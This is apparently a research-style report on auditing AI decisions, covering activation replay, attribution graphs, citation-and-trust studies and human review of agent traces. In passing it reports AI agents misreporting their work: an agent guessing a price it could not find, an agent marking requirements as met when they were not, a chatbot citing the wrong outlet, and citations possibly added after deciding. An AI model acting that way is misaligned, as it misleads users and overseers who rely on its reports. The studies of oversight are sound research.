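The bank doesn't have to save the activations when the model runs, because replay can recreate them from the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, these vectors alone take up about 2.6 gigabytes for an input of 10,000 tokens, while the text would fit in a small file.

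Recording the values need not disturb the run. When Yan and colleagues saved attention weights during generation, the models produced the same tokens as without recording. The third step is harder to guarantee because rounding can differ between runs. When Qi and colleagues ran an open model on 5,220 stored questions and their documents, it reproduced its stored answer in only 1,286 cases, about a quarter. They used only those cases in their main test of MIRAGE, because the internal values from a run that ends in a different answer may not explain the original one. Using another model to examine the recorded text would raise a similar problem.

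Outsiders can't take these steps with a closed model because they have neither its weights nor its activations. OmniTrace, for instance, needs attention weights that an ordinary API doesn't provide. The company that runs the model could do the analysis for an auditor, but the auditor would have to trust the company's account of what it found.

### How far the tools reach

Researchers can now apply some of these methods to large models. Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku while it was a commercial product, and Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. OmniTrace works on a model with 30 billion parameters. The detailed studies of citation markers used smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion.

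Outsiders can also build attribution graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes an independent attempt to reproduce the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* accompanied a public release that included graphs for Google's Gemma models. The *circuit-tracer* library calculates and displays the graphs, and lets users change features to test the results. It requires a model for which somebody has already trained the replacement components, so having the model's weights is not always enough.

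A bank's decision is also harder to study this way than an addition problem. The alert, the policy and the customer's profile may run to thousands of tokens. The agent may also call the model several times, so the cause of a decision could lie in an earlier call. People still have to label the features and decide which ones to group.

Even a partial graph could help the compliance officer, who otherwise has to guess which factors to test. If features related to the florist's surname contributed to "escalate", engineers could suppress them and see whether the decision changed, then rerun the agent with other surnames. If the graph contained no such features, the surname could still have influenced the decision through the error terms or through the attention patterns that the graph takes as given.

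## How readers respond to citations and explanations

If the bank's letter cites section 7.1, the florist may find the letter more convincing even before she reads that section. Some researchers measure this effect by asking people how much they trust an answer, while others check whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Random assignment determined whether a participant saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were small numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse moved over them. For some participants, the addresses were relevant search results. For others, the software picked them at random from earlier participants' questions.

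Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from zero to one citation was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their data support this only weakly. In their regression, a relevant citation added 0.39 points to the trust rating compared with no citation, and making it random took away 0.27. A random citation therefore added about 0.13 points. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a standard error of roughly 0.11 for that difference, so the true effect could easily be zero. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each person gave ten ratings and these aren't independent.

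People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which happened for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). The most likely explanation is that people check answers they already doubt. Trust in the next few answers didn't fall after a check, even when the citation was random.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence on bad citations, from an experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw AI-generated search results. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. The increase was significant for only three of the nine search queries, including one about jobs replaced by AI, and not for queries on topics such as gun control or vaccines.

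Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found weaker effects. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot. They showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. People did not trust answers with source icons significantly more or less than answers with no icons or confidence labels. Participants could not click the icons, which may have made them less persuasive than real links. On a 5-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the icons and labels no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

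A trust rating doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Ding and colleagues didn't score the chatbot's answers for correctness, so people may often have been right to trust the cited answers more. A rating also has no consequences for the person giving it, who might rate an answer 8 out of 10 but still look elsewhere before acting on it.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw responses from Theta, an invented AI that was wrong half the time, before submitting their answers. The responses came with a paragraph of supporting detail (which the researchers call an explanation), three clickable sources, both, or neither.

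| Response included | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources helped people reject wrong answers, although people still accepted more than two thirds of them. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of wrong answers in the top row is high partly because the researchers used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

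Which format works best depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they do in the table, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers than sources with an explanation only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the explanation would persuade people to accept correct answers more often than it would persuade them to accept wrong ones.

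Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, but listed its population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, so the difference could partly reflect those three questions. Still, it suggests that a fluent and consistent justification can make an error harder to spot.

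### How the same links can raise trust and expose errors

The results on trust and reliance are compatible, and Kim and colleagues found a version of both. When they added sources to wrong answers that had no explanation, the average rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. But the links also gave people a way to discover the error, and the share who accepted those answers fell by 10 percentage points.

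Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so for them the links could only be a sign of quality. Those who did open one often found a page that contradicted Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta for this reason. They could do this because all the sources were real and mostly accurate. The broken and invented links in Li and Aral's experiment could make an answer look well researched, but readers couldn't use them to correct it.

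But opening links doesn't seem to account for the whole benefit. Participants rejected 19.5% of wrong answers when there were no sources, 24.2% when there were sources but they opened none, and 37.0% when they opened at least one. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, suggests that Kim and colleagues' sources may have helped mainly because the linked sites looked credible. That could explain why people trusted the answers more, but it's less clear why a credible address would lead someone to reject an answer. Participants also chose whether to open sources, so those who did may already have been more careful. Even after opening a source, they accepted nearly two thirds of wrong answers.

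### How often people open the sources

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) presents a UK survey that Ipsos ran for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). According to Press Gazette, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. The Brussels Times puts the figure at 41% for search results without AI. The AOP has an interest in the result because the publishers it represents lose traffic when readers stop at the AI's answer, although Ipsos did the polling.

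Other surveys have found higher rates. In a Reuters Institute survey of people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, of whom 94.7% said they verified answers, by whatever method, some but not all of the time, and only 14 said they always did.

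Records of actual behavior show much less clicking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing data of 900 US adults. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, Pew reports that users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students' click rate was only about 12% for ChatGPT, the chatbot whose references they used most.

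| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot news users who say they always or often click through | 42% |
| Reeves (AOP survey) | ChatGPT users who say they would click at least one media link | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | Responses with sources where the participant opened one | 26% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for the most-used chatbot | 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | Cited answers where the mouse moved over a citation | 10% |
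| Pew Research Center | Visits with an AI summary where the user clicked a link in it | 1% |

The table doesn't provide a single figure for how often people check, because its rates measure different things. Some count people, others count answers, and the Pew figure includes many searches whose results nobody had reason to verify. A click also doesn't necessarily mean that someone checked the answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI more clicked more often but spent less time on the results.

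Many readers seem to judge a chatbot's answer by the name of the source it cites. In the AOP survey, about 90% of people said they would believe an answer if they trusted the cited source, compared with 10% if they distrusted it. Relying on the name is reasonable when the source supports the answer, but it also lets a false claim gain credibility from a respected name, as when Gemini wrote "according to CBC News" and linked to a different outlet.

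Making sources easier to inspect can help readers judge and revise claims. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a design that lets readers expand a citation in place to see excerpts, and then the evidence behind those excerpts. Participants wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims than with a tool for chatting with research papers, with similar effort. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a window showing the steps of the data analysis behind a claim. People with these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people with no explanation did. For the bank, this would mean quoting the relevant sentence of section 7.1 in the letter instead of giving only the section number.

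### Reading the trace of a finished decision

The compliance officer has more than a citation to rely on. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people in a similar position, who had to judge an agent's work from its trace, the displayed record of its steps. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

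In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists every step with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of the wrong outputs with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. This ranking is tentative because each format had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong outputs. Several participants who accepted wrong outputs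 said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". However, a sensible sequence of steps can still contain an error, such as a misread price.

The third study tested an improved display that combined the full trace with the specification. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. This may be partly because the new display put a green check mark next to any requirement that the agent had reported as met, even if the report was false.

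Better displays help people find events in a record. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about an agent's run with its display and 145 seconds with an existing one. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about recorded coding sessions, including where an error occurred and what caused it. They were faster and more accurate with a visual trace than with the coding tool's own logs. The answers to these questions were in the record. People find it harder to notice errors in the record itself. In the *Hearsay* study, panels of three people flagged only 37% of altered records.

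Readers' attention also fades. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising coding agents, found that people were more likely to detect a hidden defect right after a visible failure. This advantage shrank if the agent completed even one task correctly in between. An officer who has just approved fifty sound alerts may therefore be poorly prepared to question the next one.

All of these people were reading a trace, which is a form of playback. Apparently no published experiment has measured how seeing a repeat run or a changed run of an agent's decision affects people's judgment. A hundred matching reruns might make an officer much more confident in a decision, even if the agent were consistently wrong.

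### Confidence and faithfulness

Readers often take a citation as an account of how the model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine treated its responses as at least partly describing how it reached its answers. One participant thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source".

The letter's citation to section 7.1 would look the same if the agent had added it after deciding. Readers' confidence in the letter therefore measures only how plausible the explanation is, even if a thousand readers are surveyed.

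The citation can still expose a mistake if the florist, the officer or a reviewer paid by the bank checks the cited section. Otherwise, it mostly makes the decision look better supported.
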